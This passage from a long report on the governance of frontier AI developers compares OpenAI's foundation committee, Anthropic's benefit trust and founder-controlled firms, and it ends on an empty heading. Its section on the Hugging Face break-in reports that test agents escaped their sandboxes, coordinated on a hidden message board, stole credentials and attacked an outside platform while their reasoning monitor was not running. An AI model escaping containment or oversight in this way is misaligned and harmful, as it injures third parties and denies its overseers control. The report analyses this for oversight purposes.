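The memorandum addresses divided loyalty through yearly training in the duties that directors owe to each board, given by the company's own chief compliance officer with outside lawyers. The training may help directors remember which duty applies, but it does not remove the Foundation's financial interest in the company. The Foundation held a stake worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant might bias the SSC towards speed. A long halt could cost the Foundation money that it would otherwise give away, and its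 directors might sincerely see that as harm to the mission.

### The committee's record on releases

On the day the restructuring took effect, critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

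In May 2026, Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Kolter also said that requests for more information before the final review had delayed releases in many other cases, and that the company had not pushed back. This testimony, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes from the transcript, makes Weissman's claim hard to defend in its absolute form.

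It is less clear how much the delays hurt the company. Kolter did not name the models or the risks in the quoted testimony, and a company may readily accept a wait of a few days. A long delay to an important product would be harder to accept when a rival was about to release its own. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI presented this as its own choice. But managers who know that the SSC can stop a release may hold back a doubtful model before the committee has to act, so the number of formal requests is a poor measure of the SSC's influence.

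In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and argues that all three ultimately put money ahead of mission when the two conflict. The SSC's two delays suggest there are exceptions, but they do not settle whether the pattern holds when a great deal of money is at stake.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious safety failure since the restructuring involved models that OpenAI had not yet released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from accounts by both companies, outside investigators and the press.

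The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes, without access to the internet or to one another. During training, models found a way to reach the internet. From 12 May, agents also exchanged messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's network. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June the company's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".

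On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the problem and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Over a weekend, the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions. They ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI took about a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It announced its findings on 21 July. OpenAI normally uses software to monitor its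 models' written reasoning, but the software had not run on these evaluations.

The SSC's role in these events is mostly unknown. There is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about the escapes in May, June or early July, or asked it whether the evaluations should resume on 7 July. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation, so the SSC's only confirmed role began after the attack.

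If the committee did not know, the rules on information may be part of the reason. Kolter has a right to see what the company's directors see, but if employees do not recognise a warning as serious, they will not send it to the directors, and it will not reach him either. If the committee did know and let the tests continue, it judged badly. The SSC's minutes and the incident reports it received would show whether it knew.

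The power to halt a release could not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had not yet asked to release the models. The committee would have needed to use its broader right to approve model development, and someone would have had to alert it when a test went wrong. A director designing similar powers for another developer should make them explicitly cover internal tests and require staff to report any escape directly to the committee.

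### What the critics found

In a September 2026 review for Not For Private Gain, two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, assessed OpenAI's compliance with twenty commitments. Both are open critics who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. Even so, they rated five commitments as met and "presumed" that OpenAI was keeping eight more, often because they had no evidence to the contrary. They rated three as "potentially noncompliant".

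One of the rules critics said OpenAI had broken requires directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The critics based this claim largely on the Hugging Face incident and other safety failures. These are good evidence of poor safety practice, but not of what the directors considered, since directors who cared only about the mission could still have been badly informed. To establish a breach, an attorney general would need records of the directors' reasons.

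The criticism of the Foundation's staffing is better supported. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. As of September it had no chief executive, and the critics found no public sign of any employee dedicated to overseeing the company. The SSC's members were part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees.

The critics also questioned the directors' independence. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, each run a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile scorecard from October 2026, also lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares. It adds that Bret Taylor,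 who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Such ties give directors a personal reason to avoid a long shutdown, though they do not prove that anyone acted improperly.

OpenAI has answered parts of this criticism, though not always in response to the review. At the May trial, Taylor testified that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This explains why the Foundation employs no safety researchers, but not who helps the SSC check the company's work. The critics took Taylor's words as a sign that the Foundation's leaders undervalue its oversight role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began to admit assessors from four outside organisations in November. These assessors could give the committee another source of evidence.

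The critics also complained that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework, which sets the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, therefore did not mention that the SSC can halt a release or that the committee now belongs to the nonprofit. In a leadership crisis, employees who followed the document might not know that an order from the SSC was binding.

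OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework and add safeguards, and it slowed some training in the meantime. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger protection. The critics objected that OpenAI was writing the safeguards for its most dangerous class of model when it already had one.

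### A second outside director, and a stock market listing

The memorandum gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not serve on the company's board. The Foundation met the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which might mean that an existing director should have left the company's board. Delaware's version requires only that two directors be outside the company's board, and even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

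Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board and sits on the SSC, but is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano can therefore help to halt a release or replace the company's directors, but has no vote when those directors dismiss or appoint a chief executive. The memorandum guarantees observer access only for the SSC's chair, so Christiano's may depend on the continued consent of the company's board.

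Few directors would be better able than Christiano to read a safety evaluation. On his first day, he wrote publicly in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is therefore unlikely to approve the company's decisions without scrutiny.

Christiano also remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will not work on model evaluations or anything related to OpenAI there. This addresses the obvious conflict of interest, but if the government put improper pressure on OpenAI, one of the SSC's two outside members would be working for that government.

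The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. The critics asked that the report explain when the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had, and when it learned of the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum does not require the report to include any of this.

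A stock market listing would test the arrangement differently. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed the first papers for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing the work still needed on safety, Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

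A listing would not end the Foundation's power to appoint directors while it held the Class N stock, but it could make it easier for other shareholders to remove them. If new shares reduced the Foundation's stake from 26 to 15 per cent, other shareholders would need about 78 per cent of the remaining votes to remove a director, down from 90 per cent. A listing that created new shares with a vote on directors would generally need the Foundation's written approval. One that materially reduced the Class N rights would also require 21 days' notice to California's attorney general. Selling ordinary shares that did neither would not require this approval or notice, even though it would dilute the Foundation's stake.

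## Trust control: what Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board they supervise. The LTBT elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. It has no power of its own to halt a model's release. Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the company's founders and employees, acting together, have apparently been able to overrule it.

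### What the trustees can and cannot do

The LTBT is a purpose trust. Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that its trustees must use their powers to make the company combine its pursuit of profit with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. This protects the trust from investors, who have no say in who joins it. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. But if a renewal also needs a majority, any three trustees can drop another within a year, so a trustee who dissents in a crisis may soon lose the position.

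The trustees' main power comes from the single Class T share, which lets them elect four of the seven directors. Zinner notes that one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Without it, the trust can fill only three seats, one short of a majority. Trustees should know before a crisis whose approval they need and whether they also need it to remove the director in that seat.

The trust and its trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or the setting of its strategy, according to the company's listing papers, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees therefore cannot name an interim chief executive, stop a training run or decide how Anthropic should handle its dispute with the Pentagon. They can advise the board on such matters and replace directors whose decisions they think are wrong.

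*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important company decisions. The clearest example in the charter Anthropic used before its listing involved the trust's own share. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, says nobody could convert Class T stock into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. That protects the trust's right to elect directors, but it would not help a trustee who wanted to stop a release.

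The same charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. An earlier version set the notice for large share transfers at five calendar days, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a commentary on the charter. In that time, about the length of OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis, the trustees would have to read the notice, agree on a response, and persuade four directors to block the deal or find replacements who would.

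The requirement to notify the trustees of a model transfer could matter more in a leadership crisis, because it is one of the few rules at any developer that cover moving a model. But it would constrain only people who follow the charter, not a departing faction that copied the weights without telling the trustees.

### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. At first, the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The phase-in ended in November 2024. Since February 2026, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors.

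The trustees were slow to use these rights. They appointed a fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026. In May another of their directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, and his seat was still empty in early October. By then, directors chosen by the trust had held four of the seven seats for less than seven weeks.

Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until 26 October 2026, when it filed its listing papers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits. The offering, which closed on 20 November, left the trust with its four seats but gave new voting rights to two groups of insiders.

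### Votes for founders and employees

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders would get extra votes for the first time. They received these votes through the Class F share, which the founders' company holds. The share keeps 50.1 per cent of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues.

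Before the listing, common stockholders elected two of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and preferred stockholders elected the third. The founders and the trust now choose the whole board between them.

A majority of the continuing founders, four people while all seven remain, decides how to cast the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the votes cast by holders of Class A shares, the ordinary stock sold to the public. For example, if the founders split three to three over a board seat, with one undecided, and Class A holders favour a candidate by 60 to 40, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and that candidate wins. Public stockholders, who otherwise cannot affect such elections, would then decide the outcome.

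The founders would keep some influence even then, because each owns about 240 million Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Rijo reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies. A board that wanted to dismiss him should check whether those proxies belong to him personally or to whoever is chief executive.

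The listing also created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as stock with no economic rights and a vote only on certain limited matters. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had no leverage except the threat to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote on some matters, but they would lose their Class E shares, and the vote that comes with them, if they left for a competitor.

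### Who can override the trust

Anthropic has said since 2023 that stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, but for a time it did not publish the thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which later became public, sets out two routes. Until November 2025, an override needed either majorities of both the founders' voting stock and early investors' preferred stock, or 75 per cent of the votes. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, after that date the first route required 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock along with other approvals, and the second required 85 per cent of the votes.

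By October 2026, loops had found no provision in the amended charter that let other stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The listing then introduced new share classes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support.

| Period | Seats the trust could elect | Who could override it |
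|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One of five, due to rise to three | Supermajorities of stockholders, with no published figures |
| Up to November 2025 | Up to three of five | Majorities of founders' and early investors' stock, or 75 per cent of votes |
| From November 2025 | Four of seven from February 2026 | 75 per cent of founders' stock with other approvals, or 85 per cent of votes |
| After the listing | Four of seven, one with an extra approval | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

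A director or trustee should have a written record of the exact vote now required of each group, and a lawyer's opinion on whether employees who have resigned or been suspended still count. The lawyer should also advise whether founders and employees can act by signing a document or must wait for a meeting, which under Delaware law needs at least ten days' notice.

Four directors loyal to the trust could block an amendment to the company's charter, because in Delaware the board must approve a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. They would have no such power over an amendment to the trust agreement unless the agreement gave it to them.

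The new share classes make the founders a greater threat to the trust than large investors, who critics once feared would combine to remove its powers. Amazon and Google held 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's stock after the offering, but all of it is non-voting Class N. The public's Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote. Outside investors therefore cannot win a general stockholder vote against united founders, who need only the support of people who work for them to win one.

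### If the trust's directors dismiss the chief executive

If all seven board seats are full, the four directors elected by the trust can remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by a vote of four to three. They can also do so if the other three directors stay away, since four are a quorum. They do need to hold a meeting, because Amodei would have to sign any written consent. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and his sister, would ordinarily chair it.

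If one of the four directors disagrees, the motion fails by four to three. The trustees could then replace the dissenting director. Three trustees are a majority whether four or five are in office, so three people who hold no shares could in principle change the company's leadership. But if the dissenter held the seat that needs an extra approval, the trustees might remove that director and then be unable to appoint another, which would leave the board split three to three.

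Winning the vote would not remove Amodei from the board. He holds one of the seats that the general vote fills, and four founders could use the Class F share to keep him there. Unless the rules of the founders' company ended his membership when he lost his job, he would also still be a member and could argue there for overriding the trust.

The employees would then decide whether the dismissal stood. At OpenAI, most staff demanded Sam Altman's return, and the board gave way although it had no legal duty to. If Anthropic's staff were as united behind their chief executive, they and the founders could lawfully take away the trust's powers and replace its directors. If the staff were divided, or believed the directors had a good safety reason, the dismissal would probably stand. The trust's directors therefore need to explain their reasons to employees on the first day, in more detail than OpenAI's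 board did.

### If one of the trust's seats is empty

With one of the trust's seats vacant, the same vote on the chief executive is a three-to-three tie. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break ties, provided he or she was a director and had no conflict of interest. Amodei would plainly have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, so the motion would have failed on a tie.

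He would have had no such conflict in most other decisions. If the board had split three to three on whether to delay a model, he could have voted as a director and then broken the tie. While the seat was empty, the three directors chosen by the trust could not have outvoted him on anything that did not involve his personal interests.

Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, so directors should check that it still contains the old tie-break before relying on it. If it does, the position is as above. If it doesn't, any tied motion fails, and whether a model is released could depend on how the motion is worded. If managers have already approved a release, a tied motion to delay it would fail and the release would go ahead. If the company's rules instead required the board's approval, a tied motion to approve the release would stop it.

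The trustees can end this kind of deadlock by filling the seat. The directors elected by Class T may also be able to fill it. Either group could do so in less than a day if a candidate had agreed in advance to serve. But the trustees left Kreps's seat empty for at least four months in 2026, when no public crisis required them to act quickly. They would do better to keep two or three candidates ready, already checked for conflicts and given any extra approval the seat requires.

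### If most of the founders leave at once

The Class F share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, so four of the seven could leave without ending it. Two of the remaining three would then form a majority and control 50.1 per cent of the general vote.

If five founders cease to be members of the founders' company, the 90-day period begins. During that period, the two who remain must agree on how to use the share, or its votes follow those of Class A. After that, the share lapses, and the Class A holders elect the three directors outside the trust's control. Resigning from Anthropic ends a founder's membership only if the founders' agreement says so. If it does not, five founders could go to work elsewhere and still vote the share.

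Class T stock has no expiry date. Mowshowitz writes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. This is true in the sense that its directors will be the majority on the board, but the trust would still have to find someone to manage the company.

The trust is best suited to this crisis. If both Amodeis resigned from their jobs and the board, five directors would remain, four of them chosen by the trust. Those four could form a quorum that evening and appoint an interim chief executive without waiting out the 90 days. If one trust seat were also vacant, only four directors would remain and a quorum would need all of them, so a single director who was ill or unwilling to attend could prevent a valid meeting. The remaining directors should then fill the vacancies first, since they normally need no quorum for that.

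It is unclear how the override would work after the founders leave. If it requires their votes, it may become impossible once the Class F share has lapsed, and the trustees would answer to hardly anyone. If the employees could then override the trust alone, they would have more power over the company's governance than its stockholders. Lawyers should determine which the trust agreement provides for while the founders are still there to amend it.

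### The case that the trust is weak

The oldest complaint about the trust is that outsiders can take away its powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the trust might not constrain stockholders at all, because they can amend it on undisclosed terms. The trust's defenders answer that somebody must be able to correct the trustees, who choose their own successors and lose no money if they ruin the company. Morley and colleagues describe the supermajority rule as a failsafe of this kind.

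That answer is reasonable when many people with different interests hold the failsafe. It is less persuasive now that the key votes belong to seven founders and their employees, since the trust is supposed to check the company those same people run. Still, an override that needs the staff's agreement is harder to obtain than one the founders could carry out alone. Many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might refuse to help strip the trust of its powers after a dismissal on safety grounds, though nobody has tested this.

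The complaint about secrecy is much weaker now. In early October loops was still urging Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and the company filed it within the month. The trust's conduct is harder to observe. It had no duty to make public filings of its own, and its votes, reasons and disagreements with the company can all remain private. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary by the trust, but a company's annual report would be an awkward place for the trustees to tell the public that the company had ignored their advice, if they ever needed to.

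Another weakness is enforcement. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither is likely to sue the trustees for being too lenient with the company. OpenAI's parent is a charity, so two attorneys general can hold it to its purpose. The LTBT is not set up as a charitable trust, so an attorney general would probably find it much harder to intervene if its trustees did nothing.

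Critics also doubt that the trustees know enough about AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. At the time of the October filing, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was one of the original trustees in 2023, but he left the following year and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

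The usual reply is that trustees mainly need good judgement about people, because they choose directors and do not judge models themselves. Stubbs also advises the US government on the science of national security, and could probably follow a technical briefing. In October 2026 the directors chosen by the trust were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. All three have run or helped to run large organisations, which would be useful if the chief executive left, but none is a specialist in AI safety, so they do not supply the expertise the trustees lack.

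If managers told such a board that a model was safe, its members would struggle to judge whether to believe them. The trust could appoint a safety researcher to the next empty seat. It could also ask to hear directly from the outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic, so that a warning would not have to pass through the managers it concerned.

### Lessons from foundation-owned companies

Large companies have operated under similar arrangements for decades. In Denmark, nonprofits called industrial foundations, which have no owners, control companies such as Carlsberg, Maersk and Novo Nordisk. The foundations' boards often choose their own successors, as the LTBT's trustees do.

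Economists expected foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody who controls them personally profits from managing them well. Studies mostly found that they were about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 to learn why some did better than others. They measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation's governance was from the company's management, and found that companies with greater distance performed better.

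This finding favours the LTBT's separate trustees over OpenAI's overlapping boards. However, it is a correlation, and successful companies may have found it easier to keep the two levels apart. The outcome measured was economic performance, not safety or faithfulness to a mission.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three co-authors found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often than other companies. The lower turnover could mean that foundations are patient with managers who deserve it. It could also mean that they are slow to dismiss managers who don't, which would be worrying for a developer in a leadership crisis.

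Foundations can act forcefully. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which held about a quarter of Novo Nordisk's capital but about three-quarters of its votes, disagreed with the company's board about how quickly to bring in new directors. The chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders elected replacements 24 days later, and the foundation's chair also became chair of the company. The change strengthened the foundation's control but reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen had found valuable.

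The LTBT could probably replace its directors faster than a Danish foundation could, since it alone holds the stock that elects them, but it is weaker in other ways. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has dividends to pay for staff and advice and enough votes to win a stockholder vote by itself, whereas the LTBT's Class T share pays no dividends and carries no general vote. A public authority also supervises Danish foundations, while in the United States courts and attorneys general have had to discipline trusts such as Hershey and Bishop.

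## Developers controlled by a founder or a parent company

Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet all train frontier models, but none has a charity or trust above its board. At each company, one or two founders hold most of the votes, so they choose the directors who supervise management. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI developer xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Alphabet owns Google, which makes the Gemini models through its Google DeepMind unit.

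### Who can remove whom

All three companies have Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and belong mostly to the founders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, controls more than 61 per cent of its votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Meta's directors have a board's ordinary power to dismiss him. But as long as Class B shares carry most of the votes, Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012) allows shareholders to act by signing a document instead of holding a meeting. Zuckerberg could therefore replace the directors within days of his dismissal, and the new board could reinstate him.

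SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. Under SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, he serves as chair and chief executive "if willing", and removing him from either post or from the board requires a majority of the Class B votes. Musk holds more than nine-tenths of those. Based on the figures in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, he would have about 84 per cent of all votes after the company's stock market listing, counting his share options. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the removal clause "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive.

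About a fifth of SpaceX's votes come from shares that Musk can already vote but has not yet earned. He can keep a billion Class B shares only if the company reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. Another 302 million depend partly on data centres away from Earth.

Control of Alphabet is less secure. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about 53 per cent of the votes, but neither has a majority alone. They sit on the board, but Sundar Pichai runs the company. If the board dismissed Pichai and both founders objected, they could replace the directors. If the founders disagreed with each other, other shareholders would decide.

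The head of an AI unit has much less protection than a controlling founder. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, which he had co-founded. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to model delays and a string of senior departures. *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Hassabis became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge as a senior vice president. Pichai told staff of the changes in a published message, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). It is unclear how far Hassabis chose them. Either way, Alphabet could replace the head of a leading frontier developer without a shareholder vote or an outside body's consent.

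### Two safeguards that did not last

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control over their London laboratory. When Google bought it in 2014, they made an ethics board a condition of the sale, but Google never published the names of the board's members. From about 2015, the founders sought a separate legal structure for DeepMind, similar to a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI.

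The talks lasted about six years. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Hassabis had told staff in April that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research instead.

Google did not explain its refusal in detail, but it probably had financial reasons. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent waived about £1.1 billion of its debts that year. Google was paying for research that it increasingly wanted for its own products. The founders had already sold their shares, so they could threaten to leave but could no longer refuse to sell. Founders who want an independent body above their company should specify its powers and membership in the sale contract, while the buyer still needs their signatures.

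Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this safeguard by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The practical loss was small, since a PBC's directors answer only to shareholders, and Musk was xAI's main shareholder. But nobody outside the company had to agree to the change. xAI now belongs to a corporation whose charter allows any lawful business and does not mention a public benefit.

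### What independent directors can do

Independent directors can investigate, hire advisers and record their objections in the minutes. SpaceX's audit committee can choose its own advisers and approve their fees, which would let it commission an outside review of a model without asking Musk. At the time of the listing, SpaceX had named only two members to the audit committee and had up to a year to add a third. The company also relies on a Nasdaq exemption for controlled companies, so the committee that recommends new directors can include members who are not independent.

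Seven of the ten board nominees in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) were neither founders nor managers, and the board has had a separate Risk & Compliance Committee since October 2025, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026). Meta also cites its independent committees and lead independent director when defending its share structure, according to Boardroom Alpha's summary of its position. These directors can ask hard questions, but the controlling shareholder can remove them.

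Suppose three independent directors at such a company learn on a Monday that a model due out on Wednesday has failed a security test. They can demand the results and ask the full board to postpone the release. If the founder and the other directors refuse, the three can resign in protest. A listed US company must report a resignation over its policies or practices within four business days, and must file any letter the director writes about it. The public might not read the warning until the following week, when the model is already in use. Directors in this position should offer the letter to a regulator before they resign, while they still have access to the test results.

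A founder whom investors cannot remove could also be an advantage for safety. Meta argues that its structure lets it focus on the long term, and such a founder is free to hold back a profitable model for a year. But this protection depends entirely on the founder's judgement, and if that judgement is poor, the founder's votes prevent anyone from correcting it.

### Duties of the controller, and suits to enforce them

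A controlling shareholder may ordinarily vote for selfish reasons. TipRanks' *Risk Factors* reproduces Meta's warning to investors that Zuckerberg owes a fiduciary duty as a director and officer but can vote his shares in his own interests. Delaware courts impose a further duty on controllers who use their power to profit at the company's expense, for example by selling it another business they own. If shareholders challenge such a deal, the controller may have to prove that the price and the process were fair. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI, with Musk in control of both, is this kind of deal, although SpaceX is now a Texas company. Releasing a dangerous model usually isn't, because the founder and the other shareholders all hope to gain from it, and the business judgment rule would normally protect the decision.

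Shareholders who think the directors have failed in their duties can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They must usually first show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Before filing, they can ask to inspect the company's books for evidence.

The claim most relevant to AI safety is that directors failed to oversee a serious risk. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have required proof that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the risk to them or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell sued after contaminated products killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board appeared to have had no committee, regular process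 or schedule for discussing food safety.

A developer's board would be vulnerable to a similar claim if it never discussed model safety, but probably not if it received a safety report every quarter and believed it, even if the report was poor. Shareholders would have a stronger case if the directors had knowingly let the company break a law, because directors' duty of loyalty forbids that even when it is profitable. Shareholders, as well as the regulator, could therefore help enforce a statute requiring safety tests.

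Shareholder derivative suits come after the damage and take years. Shareholders sued Facebook's directors in 2018 over failures to protect users' privacy. The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) went to shareholders that December. By then ChatGPT, which did not exist when the case began, was three years old. A judge can issue an urgent order to prevent harm, but in a derivative suit only harm to the company counts, and the people whom a released model might injure mostly have no part in the case.

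A slow lawsuit can still improve future oversight. In 2025 Alphabet settled a derivative case that pension funds had brought in 2021 over its antitrust problems. It promised to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a Risk & Compliance Committee.

### New limits in Delaware and Texas

Founders who control companies have recently become harder to sue. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says in TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026) that until a few years ago Delaware's courts were scrutinizing controlled companies more and more closely. The state's legislature relaxed the rules in March 2025. A controller's deal with the company is now generally safe from challenge if either an independent committee or the disinterested shareholders properly approve it, whereas previously both had to. Buying out the other shareholders still requires both approvals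 for the same protection. Controllers also no longer owe damages for mere carelessness.

The same Delaware law mostly limits inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Staff are likely to give their first warnings about a model in emails and chat messages, which are much harder to obtain. Directors who want a later court to understand a safety dispute should have those warnings copied into the board papers.

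Texas went further in May 2025. State law now presumes that the directors of a listed Texas company acted properly unless shareholders prove something as serious as fraud or a knowing breach of the law. The company can also require shareholders to hold as much as 3 per cent of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. At SpaceX's listing, 3 per cent was about 390 million shares. SpaceX's bylaws send most disputes to the new Texas Business Court, and to private arbitration if a court will not transfer them there. Lipton told TechCrunch that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit".

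To propose a vote on company policy, SpaceX's shareholders must have held $1 million of stock, or 3 per cent of the voting shares, for six months. They must also solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Musk has more than 80 per cent, so nobody can meet the second requirement without soliciting him. Shareholders can make proposals more easily at Meta, but they rejected all those from outside investors at its 2026 meeting, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*.

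Supporters of the new laws argue that lawyers were bringing too many weak cases and that companies were leaving Delaware to escape them. That may be a fair complaint about suits over pay and mergers. But at a frontier developer without a trust or foundation, these suits are among the few legal tools available to people the founder doesn't control.

### If the founder dies

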